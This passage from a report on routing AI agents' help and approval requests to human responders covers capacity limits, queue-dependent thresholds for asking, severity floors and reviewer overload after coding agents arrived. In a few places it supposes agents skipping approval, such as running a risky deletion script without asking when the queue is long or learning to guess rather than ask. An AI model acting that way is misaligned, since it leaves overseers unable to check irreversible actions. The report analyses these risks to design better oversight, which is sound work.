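In practice, the system has to learn the chances of error from data. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard way to do this. A model scores each expert on each case, and the case goes to the expert with the highest score. Training raises the scores of experts whose total cost on that case was low. Montreuil and colleagues prove that if the training loss is within u of its minimum, the average cost of the routing decisions is within 2√(Cu) of the lowest possible, where C is the highest cost a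 decision can have. If C is 1 and u is 0.01, the average cost is at most 0.2 above the minimum. This is a weak guarantee, and u must be cut to a quarter to halve that gap.

The method also extends to choosing what extra information an expert should receive. Suppose expert 1 has a penalty of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The best choice is expert 1 without the information. But if training multiplies one loss for the choice of expert by another for the choice of information, it can favour expert 2, because expert 1's high penalty with the information counts against it even though nobody would choose that option. Scoring each combination of expert and information avoids this error. For a help request, the choice might be whether to pay for a database search before sending the question to a particular responder.

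Standard training requires every expert's answer to every past case, but in a live queue normally only one person answers each request. A fixed fee also doesn't limit anyone's workload, so if many expensive cases arrive, the specialist in the table gets them all.

### Learning skills under workload limits

Several groups have added workload limits to learning to defer, but their methods mostly learn from data collected beforehand, according to Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*. Wu and colleagues' method learns during live operation and sees only the chosen responder's result. The responders may be people or AI models, and each has a fixed long-run share of the requests.

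Under these limits, the best rule provably gives each request to the responder whose chance of answering it correctly, minus a penalty for using that responder's capacity, is highest. With two responders, one gets the requests on which their advantage over the other is greatest. In this example, four types of request are equally common and the expert can take a quarter of all requests.

| Type of request | Expert is right | Colleague is right | Expert's advantage |
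|---|---|---|---|
| Routine command | 98% | 97% | 1 point |
| Data question | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Database change | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Billing dispute | 85% | 80% | 5 points |

Overall accuracy is highest, at 88%, when the expert takes the database changes. Giving the expert routine commands, where their own accuracy is highest, lowers the overall figure to 81%, below the 83% from random assignment with the same shares. Any penalty between 10 and 30 points on the expert's time produces the best assignment.

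Neither the skills nor the prices are known at the start, so the algorithm estimates both. It keeps a running total for each responder, which Wu and colleagues call a virtual queue, although no requests wait in it. After each request, the algorithm subtracts each responder's share from their total and adds 1 to the chosen responder's total, never letting a total fall below zero. The next request goes to the responder with the highest estimated accuracy minus η times their total, where η (eta) sets how strictly the algorithm enforces the shares. Once the algorithm sees whether the answer was right, it updates that responder's accuracy estimate.

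Suppose η is 0.5, the expert's share is 25%, the colleague's is 75%, and several database changes arrive in a row. The expert takes the first because their estimated accuracy is 0.90 and the colleague's is 0.60. The expert's total rises to 0.75, which cuts their score for the second request to 0.90 − 0.375, or 0.525. The colleague's score is still 0.60, so the colleague takes it. The expert's total is then 0.5 and the colleague's is 0.25, which gives them scores of 0.65 and 0.475, so the third request goes to the expert.

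#### The guarantee and what it costs

Regret is the expected shortfall in right answers compared with the best rule that keeps to the same shares and knows everyone's skills from the start. Wu and colleagues prove that after T requests, regret is at most η × T plus the shortfall from having to learn the skills. With η at 0.5, this allows one extra wrong answer for every two requests, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. Regret per request is guaranteed to shrink towards zero only if η gets smaller as T grows. The full result also requires exploring by Thompson sampling, which draws each skill estimate at random from the values that the data make plausible.

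A smaller η controls workloads less tightly. For two responders and 10,000 requests, the theoretically recommended η is 0.014. At that value, the proven limit on how far a responder can exceed their share is 145 requests, compared with 8 when η is 0.5.

#### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested four versions of the algorithm on eight datasets, with η at 0.5. All four made fewer errors on average than random assignment with the same shares, on every dataset and at every split they tried. The reduction ranged from 0.6 percentage points on a dataset about shopping coupons to 10.7 on one about bank customers. On images of possible tumours, two classifiers were each wrong 31% of the time. Giving each classifier half the images, assigned by estimated skill, cut the error rate to about 23%. An optimistic benchmark, which learned from all the data in advance and had no workload limits,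 had an error rate of 16%.

Versions that always used the current best estimate did about as well as versions with Thompson sampling. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shares provide the exploration, because everyone keeps getting requests. Collecting bank tasks into batches of 100 and assigning each batch as a whole reduced errors a little further, but tasks had to wait for their batch to fill. Very large batches did worse because feedback came too late.

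We can learn little about human responders from these results. In seven of the eight datasets, both responders were software. The eighth used one person's recorded labels for 200 noisy images, each repeated ten times, so the simulated responder never got tired, became busy or improved. The algorithm also got immediate feedback on whether each answer was right.

A share of requests is also only a rough measure of workload. If 8 six-minute requests arrive per hour, an expert with a 25% share is busy 20% of the time. If 80 arrive, the same share is two hours of work per hour. The organisation would have to recalculate the shares when arrival rates or answering times change, and the rule doesn't account for how many requests are waiting.

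### How routing distorts what the organisation learns

Estimating responders' skills while routing requests by skill can distort the estimates. The most obvious problem is that the best responder gets too much work. *Treating Crowdsourcing as Examination* (2022) describes QASCA, which updates each worker's confusion matrix as answers come in and gives the next task to whoever is most likely to answer it correctly. With a few permanent responders and no workload limit, such a rule would send nearly everything to one person.

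The system may also never try a new responder. If it assumes that the newcomer is right 50% of the time and a colleague has a record of 80%, it keeps choosing the colleague, even if the newcomer would be right 95% of the time. Ho and Vaughan point out that no algorithm can come close to the best assignment if the people it rarely encounters are much better than the rest.

A responder's recorded accuracy also depends on which requests they receive. In the example with four types, the best rule gives the expert only database changes, and their recorded accuracy is 90%. The colleague handles the other three types and has a recorded accuracy of 87%. The recorded gap is 3 points, but it would be 11.5 points if both handled the same mix of requests.

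The damage usually shows when a responder approves a dangerous command, but when they refuse a safe one, the agent drops it or finds another way. Nobody learns that the refusal was wrong, so a responder who refused everything would appear to make no mistakes.

The three main remedies address different parts of this.

| Remedy | Untested responders | Overloaded experts | Wrong refusals | Shared mistakes |
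|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved exploration: assign a fixed percentage of requests at random | Helps | Does not help | Helps only if someone checks the refusals | Helps if outcomes reveal the truth |
| Seeded test cases: mix in requests with known answers | Helps | Does not help | Helps | Helps if the answers don't come from the same people |
| Capacity prices: deduct a charge for each responder's time | Helps if everyone has a share | Helps | Does not help | Does not help |

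Reserving a small share of requests for exploration lowers accuracy only slightly. In the example with four types, assigning 10% of requests at random would lower accuracy from 88% to 87.5%, or about five more wrong answers per 1,000 requests. An organisation could limit random assignment to requests where someone can undo a mistake, but it would then learn nothing about who handles the other requests well.

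Seeded test cases can cover irreversible decisions safely, because nothing happens if the answer is wrong. But giving ten responders twenty test cases for each of four types, at 6 minutes a case, takes 80 hours of their time. Twenty answers are enough to spot someone who guesses, but not to distinguish 80% accuracy from 90%. Ho and colleagues suggest that a requester without known answers can create them by giving a few tasks to many workers, but this brings back the problem of Ben and Carla. For help requests, better sources of known answers are past incidents with a clear outcome and commands that someone has tried on a copy of the system.

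Capacity prices protect experts' time best, but they depend on skill estimates. Routing by these prices also keeps sending people the requests they already appear to be good at, so an organisation would still need some random assignments or test cases to check the estimates. Ho and Vaughan's algorithm stops exploring after its opening phase, which suits a project with a fixed number of tasks. Permanent responders gain and lose skills, so their organisation should keep exploring at a low rate and give older results less weight.

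## Asking less when the queue is long

Agents can reduce the load on responders by acting on their own judgment or looking for the answer themselves instead of asking. The case for this is stronger when the queue is long, because each question can then delay many others.

### The price of a responder's time

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) analyses the decision without a queue. An agent has to make a yes-or-no choice on a person's behalf and estimates how likely it is to be right. Asking takes the person's time, and a wrong choice costs more than that time is worth. The agent should ask if its confidence is below

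1 − (cost of the person's time) / (cost of an error).

If an answer takes $6 of someone's time and a mistake costs $200, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 97% sure. This rule works only if the agent's confidence estimates are accurate. An agent that overstates its confidence by 5 points won't ask until the real chance of error exceeds 8%. At that point, acting alone costs $16 on average, compared with $6 for asking.

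When there is a queue, asking also causes delay. Suppose the responder from the earlier examples already has n requests, counting the one in hand. With exponential answering times, the order of answering doesn't change the total time that requests spend in the system, so we can assume the new request always goes last, behind even those that arrive after it. It then delays no other request, but it stays until the responder has cleared everything else. The responder finishes 10 requests an hour while 8 arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 2 an hour, and n + 1 requests take (n + 1)/2 hours to clear. Asking therefore adds 30 × (n + 1) minutes to the total time, whatever order the responder uses.

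In general, if d is the delay cost of one request per hour, λ the arrival rate and μ the rate at which the responder can answer, the agent should ask if

chance of error × cost of error > cost of the person's time + d × (n + 1) / (μ − λ).

Economists call the last term a shadow price, a cost that a decision imposes but nobody is billed for. The table uses a delay cost of 10 cents a minute, or $6 an hour.

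| Requests already with the responder | Shadow price | Full cost of asking | Chance of a $200 error that justifies asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3 | $9 | 4.5% |
| 4 | $15 | $21 | 10.5% |
| 9 | $30 | $36 | 18% |
| 19 | $60 | $66 | 33% |

These prices assume that other agents keep asking at the same rate. If those agents also follow the rule, fewer requests arrive when the queue is long, so it clears faster and the true price is lower. The price also starts much lower in a pool with a free responder.

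### A threshold that follows the backlog and the AI's reliability

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives a rule for sending tasks to people together with the shadow price that the rule uses. In its model, tasks arrive at random, each with a risk score, and the system either lets the AI handle a task or passes it to a queue of human experts. The AI's reliability also changes at random, for example because the data drift away from what it learned. The shadow price is the increase in total expected future cost when the queue grows by one task. A task goes to a person if the expected loss from automating it is at least the review fee plus the shadow price.

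The risk score above which a person should review a task provably never falls as the backlog grows, because each additional task in the queue costs at least as much as the one before. In one simulation, review costs 2 and automating a task with risk score s costs 50s² on average. If adding a task to the queue has no further cost (a shadow price of zero), people should review every task with a score above 0.2, which is 66% of them. If the backlog raises the shadow price to 6, the threshold rises to 0.4 and they review only 23%.

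When the AI becomes less reliable, each automated task is riskier, which favours asking, but the queue is also likely to fill up with other risky tasks, which raises the price of asking. In the simulation, unreliability doubles the loss from errors, so at a price of 6 the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.28. Wang and Rachev prove that the threshold falls in general only if unreliability raises the expected loss, at every risk score, by at least as much as it raises the price. Their simulation probably doesn't meet this condition, because a task with a risk score of zero has no expected loss whether or not the AI is reliable, so the condition would hold only if the price did not rise at all.

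The simulated savings are also doubtful. Wang and Rachev report an average cost of 58.37 for the best fixed threshold, 27.00 for one that adjusts to the backlog, and 26.05 for one that also adjusts to reliability, so nearly all the reported gain comes from adjusting to the backlog. They blame the fixed threshold's cost partly on massive queues, but its queue held only 0.22 tasks on average, so hardly any tasks reached a reviewer. If the costs are per minute, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23 by the Erlang C formula, less than the policy they call optimal. The theorem about the backlog doesn't depend on these numbers, but how much a moving threshold saves remains unknown.

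### When to search and when to ask

An agent that lacks a fact may be able to look it up instead of guessing. Wang and colleagues model several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search its records once or do one unit of work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. The person is available with probability a and answers at most one question per period, while the agent keeps working. For every period a task is unfinished, the model adds a penalty equal to the task's delay weight w. It also adds c for each search, κ (kappa) for the interruption from each question, and η (eta) for each answer.

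The agent doesn't know whether the records contain the fact, and each failed search makes it less likely that they do. If there is a 60% chance at first that they contain it, and a search finds a recorded fact half the time, the first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. The next search's chance is 21% after one failure and 2% after five.

Consider an agent with no other work left. Wang and colleagues prove that its best policy needs only two thresholds on the number of failed searches. One tells it when to ask. The other tells it when to stop searching while it waits for the person, which is when

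chance that the next search succeeds × (η + w/a) ≤ c.

A successful search saves the answer fee and an expected wait of 1/a periods. With w and η at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0.1, the saving is 3, so an agent waiting for an answer stops searching after five failures. If κ is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once and keep searching while it waits. It should ask after three failed searches if κ is 8, and after six if κ is 60, which is one more than a waiting agent would make.

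Other work can make it worth asking sooner. The table gives the total expected cost when w, κ and η are 1, c is 0.1, and the person is available half the time. In this example, a single search has a 50% chance of finding the fact, and if it fails, the records don't hold it.

| The agent's other work | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
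| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. If it has other work, searching takes time away from that work, but the person can answer while the agent keeps working. In this example, having other work raises the chance that the person will have to answer from 50% to 75%. The advantage of asking first also depends on being able to withdraw the question, since an agent that couldn't search after asking would do better to search first. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it is designed.

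### How a third task changes the order of the first two

The calculation for a single agent leaves out the delay its question causes for other agents. Wang and colleagues use three tasks to show that this delay can change which question the person should answer first.

| Task | Delay weight | Chance that one search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

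The person is always available, and none of the agents has other work. A search costs 0.01, and a question costs 0.10 to send and answer.

With only A and B, the person should answer A first while B's agent searches. The first period costs 5.11, and there is a 90% chance that B needs another period and an answer, which together cost 1.10, so the expected total is 6.10. If the person answers B first, the first period also costs 5.11, but there is a 25% chance of a further 4.10 for A, so the expected total is 6.14.

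If C joins them, answering A first leaves C, and probably B, waiting for the person, and the total is 7.65. Answering B first while A's agent searches gives a total of 7.36, because A's agent will probably resolve A without help, leaving the person free for C. The person should now answer B first, even though nothing about A or B has changed.

Suppose software scored each task using only that task's own features, and the person always answered the highest-scoring task. To be optimal, A would have to score above B in the first case and below it in the second, so no such score can be optimal in every case.

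### Pricing attention between pairs of tasks

As with fleets of robots, calculating the best plan for all tasks together quickly becomes impractical. The pairwise coordination policy of Wang and colleagues instead solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair. The price of shared attention for a pair is the extra cost when the two tasks share one person instead of having one each. If neither agent can search or has other work, one of them waits an average of 1/a periods longer, where a is the probability that the person is available in a given period. The agent with the smaller delay weight waits, so the price is that weight divided by a. With weights of 4 and 1 and a person available half the time, the price is 1/0.5 = 2.

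The policy estimates future costs by adding the cost of each task and of each pair of tasks. In each period it chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two questions remain open. If only the person can answer, the policy provably costs at most twice the optimum. This case includes requests for approval, because an agent can't find permission in old files. The proof uses two lower bounds on any policy's cost, one from the agents' remaining work and one from the queue for the person, and shows that the policy costs no more than their sum. In 180 test cases where only the person could answer, the worst result was 6% above the optimum.

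Wang and colleagues tested the policy on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, some of which agents could resolve by searching. Its cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was at most 1.87% above it. The cost was 18% lower than when always asking the question with the highest delay weight, 31% lower than when asking in random order, and 29% lower than when searching once and then asking.

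Most of this gain comes from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. A version that did this but ignored the delay to other tasks had a cost only about 1% higher than the pairwise policy's. In simulations of larger groups, the pairwise policy's advantage over this version grew from 2% with four tasks to 12% with 48. However, the pairwise policy needs estimates of how often the person is available. When these were 20 percentage points too low, the simpler version did better on average.

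Another experiment ran the policies with language models that chose suppliers for four purchases at a time. The agents had to extract prices, calculate costs and judge whether a packet of documents contained the missing delivery limit. A script stood in for the human and always answered correctly. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it sometimes tied with others. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, it cost 11.2% less than the version that ignored other tasks.

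With only ten groups of tasks per setting, the standard deviation of that saving was 27.2%, so the average alone could easily be due to chance. The mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%, which makes the result more credible. The study tested the order of work under ideal conditions, in which the agents made no mistakes and there were no wrong answers, misleading records or people replying in bursts.

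### Learning when to ask from answers that arrive late

All these rules depend on how often the AI is wrong, and the evidence for that comes from the same queue. If the AI acts alone, often nobody checks the result. If it asks, the responder's answer shows whether the AI would have been right, but only after the wait.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents KL-PBD, an algorithm that considers the backlog when deciding whether to ask an expert. A language model answers the same question 20 times, and the share of matching answers serves as its confidence level. The algorithm learns how accurate the model is at each confidence level. It passes a question to an expert if the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of expert time plus a penalty that depends on the backlog.

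KL-PBD estimates the accuracy of each confidence level as the lowest value that the data make plausible. If it used the average accuracy so far, a few lucky answers could make it stop asking about a level, and it would never collect the evidence to correct the mistake. In experiments with 100,000 questions, a level with 9 right answers out of 10 counts as only about 15% accurate, and one with 90 out of 100 as about 68%. Under the penalties used in those experiments, it is never worth consulting the expert about answers that are more than 69% likely to be right. The algorithm may therefore need about a hundred expert answers before it stops asking about a level that is 90% accurate. It needs fewer when the queue is long, because the backlog lowers the accuracy it requires.

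Saketos and colleagues prove that the extra cost of having to learn grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the extra cost per question shrinks towards zero. They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of medical exam questions, using stored correct answers in place of an expert. On the medical questions, unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for a smaller one. A rule that trusted the agreement without correcting for this had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best version of KL-PBD on those questions, but it did about as well on the mathematics problems over the same period.

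Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study a similar problem on social platforms. Their rule sends a post to reviewers if the expected harm of deciding without them exceeds a threshold that rises with the number of posts of that type already waiting. This expected harm can be highest for posts that seem easy to classify. Suppose posts of one type are equally likely to do 1 unit of harm or 1 unit of good, so keeping or removing them all without review loses 0.5 per post on average. Posts of another type do good on average, but one in ten does 20 units of harm, so keeping them all loses 2 per post. Review is more useful for the second type, even though the first seems harder to classify.

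Lykouris and Weng also show that the usual way of exploring, which treats uncertain cases optimistically, collects too few labels because it ignores how each label improves later decisions. Their algorithm therefore sends some posts to review just for the label. Reviewers take these posts first, and at most one of them can wait at a time. For other posts, the next review goes to the type with the longest queue, adjusted for review speed, so a rare but dangerous type could wait behind common, mild ones.

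### Screening requests with a second AI

Another way to shorten the queue is to have a second AI check the work before a person does. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models a system in which AI workers produce output, an AI judge may return it for revision, and people must approve everything that is released. Raising the threshold for asking, by contrast, can release work that no person has reviewed.

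Suppose 70 of every 100 outputs are good, and the judge rejects 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. People then review 62 outputs and approve 56. Each human review yields 29% more approved work than without the judge, but the AI workers have to produce 25% more output for the same number of approvals. The judge helps if human reviewers are the bottleneck. If the workers are already busy, replacing the good outputs it rejects leaves them less time for new tasks, and total output falls.

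The bottleneck can also change which kind of work the judge should check first. Lin and Zhang compare tasks where the judge is strict, letting few errors through but rejecting much good work, with tasks where it is lenient. When reviewers are scarce, the judge should check the strict type first, because the work it passes wastes little of their time. When workers are scarce, it should check the lenient type first, because that creates less rework. These results come from a mathematical approximation for large systems and concern total output, so they don't show how long an urgent request would wait.

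### How a rising threshold can suppress severe requests

If the threshold for asking rises with the queue, an agent will sometimes do something dangerous without asking. Suppose an agent wants to run a clean-up script that has a 0.1% chance of deleting records worth $30,000, an expected loss of $30. In the first table, asking costs $21 with four requests ahead, so the agent asks. With nine ahead, asking costs $36, so the agent runs the script without asking.

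If the figures are right, this minimises the average cost. But an agent can hardly check a probability of 0.1%, since it would see on average one failure per thousand scripts. If the true probability is 0.5%, the expected loss is $150, and the agent should ask even with 40 requests ahead of it.

As with default-allow, the probability of harm may be higher during an overload. Suppose a fault affects 2% of hours and causes a long queue in 80% of them, while other hours have a long queue 5% of the time. A long queue then implies about a 25% chance of a fault. If a fault raises the chance of deletion from 0.1% to 2%, the expected loss given a long queue is about $170, more than five times the agent's estimate. Wang and Rachev allow for unreliable periods, but the system in their model always detects when one has begun.

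Similar pressure affects how thoroughly people check AI work. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate that when the queue is long, the cost-minimising reviewer checks only riskier drafts and spends less time on each, "reducing scrutiny precisely when it would matter the most". A higher cost of errors has the opposite effect.

Hospitals appear to ration intensive care in this way. *High ICU occupancy influences patient disposition from the ED* reports that, among 3,067 patients admitted from emergency departments, patients were less likely to go to intensive care when it was fuller. The study left out patients who already needed life support, so it can't show whether the threshold for admission to intensive care also rises for the most severe cases.

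### Severity floors

A severity floor is a rule that certain actions, such as payments above a set amount or deletions without a backup, always go to a person, however long the queue is. It protects against a wrong probability estimate only if it ignores how likely a bad outcome is and depends on how bad the outcome could be and whether someone could undo it. The congestion price applies only to the remaining requests.

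Wang and Rachev include a safety limit that does not depend on the queue, but the limit caps only the average loss from automated tasks. A rare disaster with a low risk score can stay under it because its small probability barely changes the average. KL-PBD has no such limit. It weights every error equally, and when its queue is full, at eight questions in the experiments, the system sends the model's answer regardless of confidence.

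Wang and Rachev prove that a safety limit is sustainable only if it sends people fewer tasks on average than they can handle. In their simulation, 10 tasks arrive each minute and the AI is unreliable a fifth of the time. If people must see every task with a score above 0.3, or above 0.2 in unreliable periods, they receive 4.7 tasks a minute on average. Five reviewers who each finish 1.2 a minute can handle 6, so they keep up on average, although the queue grows during unreliable periods.

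If the limits are 0.2 and 0.1, reviewers receive 7 tasks a minute. Their capacity is 6 (five times 1.2), so the queue would grow without limit. Wang and Rachev incorrectly give the capacity as 7.5, which would be enough.

Requests under the floor should also go first, because an answer that comes too late is little use. If 10% of the single responder's 8 requests an hour fall under the floor, those requests wait about 6.5 minutes on average, even when the responder is always busy and however many routine requests are waiting. The agent must hold the action until someone answers, and actions that are safe to leave undone are denied by default.

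Requiring human approval for too many actions makes oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as requests accumulate, and finds that safety peaks when the system sends them only some of its actions. Organisations therefore have to keep a short list of actions that always need approval and check how much work it creates in the busiest hours. They should also enforce the list outside the agent, for example by having the payment system block large transfers until a person approves them, so that an agent that misjudges an action can't skip the request.

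## How responders change when the queue grows

The queueing formulas treat a responder's speed and accuracy as fixed, however many requests are waiting. But people with a long queue may hurry, get tired or check less carefully, and each of these reactions changes the queue.

### Speeding up, then slowing down

Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested this with records from two services at a large American teaching hospital. In the first, patient transport, staff move patients around the hospital, and a trip takes 13 minutes on average. Across 17,000 trips, a 20% increase in the share of busy transporters was associated with trips about 3% faster. Long stretches of heavy work slowed trips down. When Kc and Terwiesch estimated both effects together, an increase in the share of busy transporters from 76% to 86% shortened a trip by about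 1.5%, but four hours of load 10 percentage points above the shift's average lengthened it by 0.9%. Both estimates are on the edge of statistical significance.

These changes are small, but they matter in a busy queue. For the responder who gets 8 six-minute requests an hour, answering 3% faster cuts the mean wait from 24 minutes to 20.

The second service was a heart and chest surgery unit, with 2,740 patients between 2003 and 2006 and an average stay of 13 days. When occupancy rose by 10%, stays were about 20% shorter. Most of the reduction disappeared when occupancy stayed high for a week. One extra percentage point of occupancy shortened the stay by about 2.6%, but a week at that level lengthened it by about 2.3%.

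Patients who arrived after a week in which the unit's load was 10 percentage points above normal also had a 2.2 percentage point higher risk of dying in hospital, compared with an average risk of 6.8%. Their odds of death were 1.4 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.07 to 1.9, so the true effect could be slight or very large. High occupancy during the stay had no significant effect on deaths in hospital, but it led to earlier discharge, which raised the risk of death in the following month by less than one in a thousand.

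Kc and Terwiesch chose the four-hour and seven-day periods because they fitted the data best, and choosing periods this way tends to exaggerate the effect of overwork. They also inferred fatigue in the surgery unit from the number of occupied beds, without data on the hours anyone worked.

Later hospital studies had similar results. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* finds that as occupancy increases, length of stay rises, then falls as staff speed up, then rises again when they can't work any harder. Powell, Savin and Savva (2012), in *Physician Workload and Hospital Reimbursement*, report that overworked physicians in a trauma department generated less revenue per patient. They studied the share of patients recorded as "high-severity", which affects what the hospital is paid, so workload may have affected the records as well as the care.

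### Code review after AI agents arrive

Nobody appears to have measured how people's speed and accuracy change as agents' help requests pile up. The closest large body of data is on code review. A programmer or an agent proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before it becomes part of the product.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University compared software companies before and after they adopted coding agents, using differences in when they adopted them. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the data cover more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies from 2021 to March 2026. Pull requests rose by 23%, but the rate at which companies completed planned features did not change significantly. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from a pull request's submission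 to its acceptance rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48. By Little's law, those two increases mean that about 83% more pull requests were open at any moment.

The delay may be due to more requests per reviewer rather than slower reviewing. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%, so if total employment stayed the same, each reviewer received about 8% more pull requests. In the running example, 8% more requests would lengthen the mean wait by 58% even if every answer took as long as before. But reviewers also asked for changes almost twice as often, and comments per pull request rose by 35%, which suggests that each one took more work. AI agents probably wrote some of the extra comments, since they wrote 23% of all review comments.

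The delay may also be recent. When Jellyfish, the company that supplied the data, described a preliminary version of the study with 100,000 engineers, it said pull requests were moving through the process faster. Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

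Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that human stages of production weaken the gains from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is hard to substitute for the other. If AI effort became ten times cheaper relative to human effort, producers would use only about 1.8 times as much of it per unit of human effort.

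### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company in more detail, analysing 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached it in the tenth month. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review.

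| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra pull requests got quick approvals or no human review. A reviewer may still read a change carefully before approving it without comment, so the figures don't show how much attention each change received.

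He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. After adjusting for how busy each author was, the researchers found that authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the week after the company accepted their AI-written change. These are crude measures that miss security holes, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so the results may not be typical.

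Code review is only partly like answering a help request. Both require a person with limited time to look at AI output, but a pull request is finished work, and its author can usually start something else, while an agent that asks a question may be stuck. Pull requests also take days, because that time includes the author's revisions. A company can let software approve a routine code change, but software can't supply a preference that only the agent's owner knows.

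### Wrong answers that come back

A hurried answer can lead to another request. Suppose 10% of the answers in the running example are wrong or unclear, and each of those requests comes back once, taking another 6 minutes. The responder now handles 8.8 requests an hour instead of 8, so utilization rises from 80% to 88%. If the repeat requests are spread out like other arrivals, the mean wait rises from 24 minutes to 0.88/0.12 × 6, or 44 minutes. The longer wait also affects requests the responder answers correctly the first time.

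If a second answer fails as often as the first, the mean wait is 48 minutes, and the queue grows without limit once 20% of answers fail. In the ten-person pool, the mean wait rises only from 1.2 minutes to 3.1 when 10% of requests return once, and adding an eleventh responder reduces it to 1.1.

Whether hurrying shortens the queue depends on how long mistakes take to fix. If the single responder spends 5 minutes on each answer instead of 6, and failed answers return as 5-minute questions, the mean wait stays below the original 24 minutes until about 24% of answers come back. If each mistake needs a 20-minute repair, a 5% error rate uses up all the time saved, and the wait would be longer than before because handling times vary more.

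Fixing bugs could become most of the human work. In the simulated teams of *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, where agents are cheap and highly capable, developers in the cheapest arrangement spend a median of 88% to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. This result follows from the simulation's assumptions about bugs and costs, so it isn't a prediction about real teams.

### Questions that agents stop asking

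Long waits also discourage questions. An agent rewarded in training for finishing quickly may learn to guess instead of asking, and an operator may turn off an approval step that delays work.

Suppose the operators in the running example stop sending 2 of the 8 requests an hour. Utilization falls to 60%, and the mean wait falls from 24 minutes to 9. If one in twenty of the unasked questions leads to a mistake that takes the responder an average of one hour to repair, repairs take up 6 minutes of every hour and utilization rises to 70%. The mean wait is then 22 minutes if every repair takes exactly an hour, and 32 minutes if repair times follow an exponential distribution. The responder has less work than at the start, but requests wait about as long or longer, and some mistakes have already done harm.

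An operator can reduce waiting by sending less work to people, as happened at the company He and colleagues studied. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from first draft to completion. This figure fell in early 2026 because more changes skipped detailed review, some through automatic approval. Among pull requests with a written human review, the same threshold was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

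An agent that asks for help less often when the queue is long can go back to asking when the queue clears, but an approval step that someone has switched off stays off until someone remembers to turn it back on. The organisation should therefore give each suspension an end date.

### How long to spend on each answer

Extra time spent on one answer also delays the requests behind it. Spending 10 more seconds on each answer adds about 28 seconds to the mean time from request to answer at 4 requests an hour, and almost 5 minutes at 8 requests an hour.

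In the table, an error costs $50, and each extra 2 minutes spent on an answer halves the chance of an error. Each minute until the answer arrives costs 10 cents. The figures are illustrative and leave out the responder's pay.

| Minutes per answer | Chance of error | Cost per request at 4 an hour | Cost per request at 8 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | $4.55 | $4.86 |
| 5 | 5.7% | $3.58 | $4.33 |
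| 6 | 4% | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| 7 | 2.8% | $2.73 | $11.91 |
| 8 | 2% | $2.71 | Grows without limit |

The best time to spend on a request is about 7.5 minutes when 4 arrive an hour and about 5 minutes when 8 arrive, so it makes sense to answer somewhat faster in busy periods. If an error cost $500, the best time at 8 an hour would be about 6.5 minutes. A responder under pressure may cut the time for every request equally, so the organisation should decide in advance which types of request keep their full time.

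*Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems* (Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan, 2026) studies how to decide together how long to spend on each customer and whom to serve first. The server in the paper is an AI model that can reason for longer or shorter periods, but a person faces the same trade-off. When customers' delay costs vary continuously, the best plan is to serve those with higher delay costs first and spend no more time on them than on the others. With only two types of customer, it can be best to serve the more patient type first and spend less time on each of them, if there are enough of them.

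Their customers differ only in how much a delay harms them, and all gain equally from a more careful answer. The rule therefore doesn't suit a request that is both urgent and dangerous to get wrong, such as one asking whether to stop a large payment. Such a request needs both priority and a careful answer, and the time has to come from requests where a mistake would do less harm.

### Spare time, breaks and rotation

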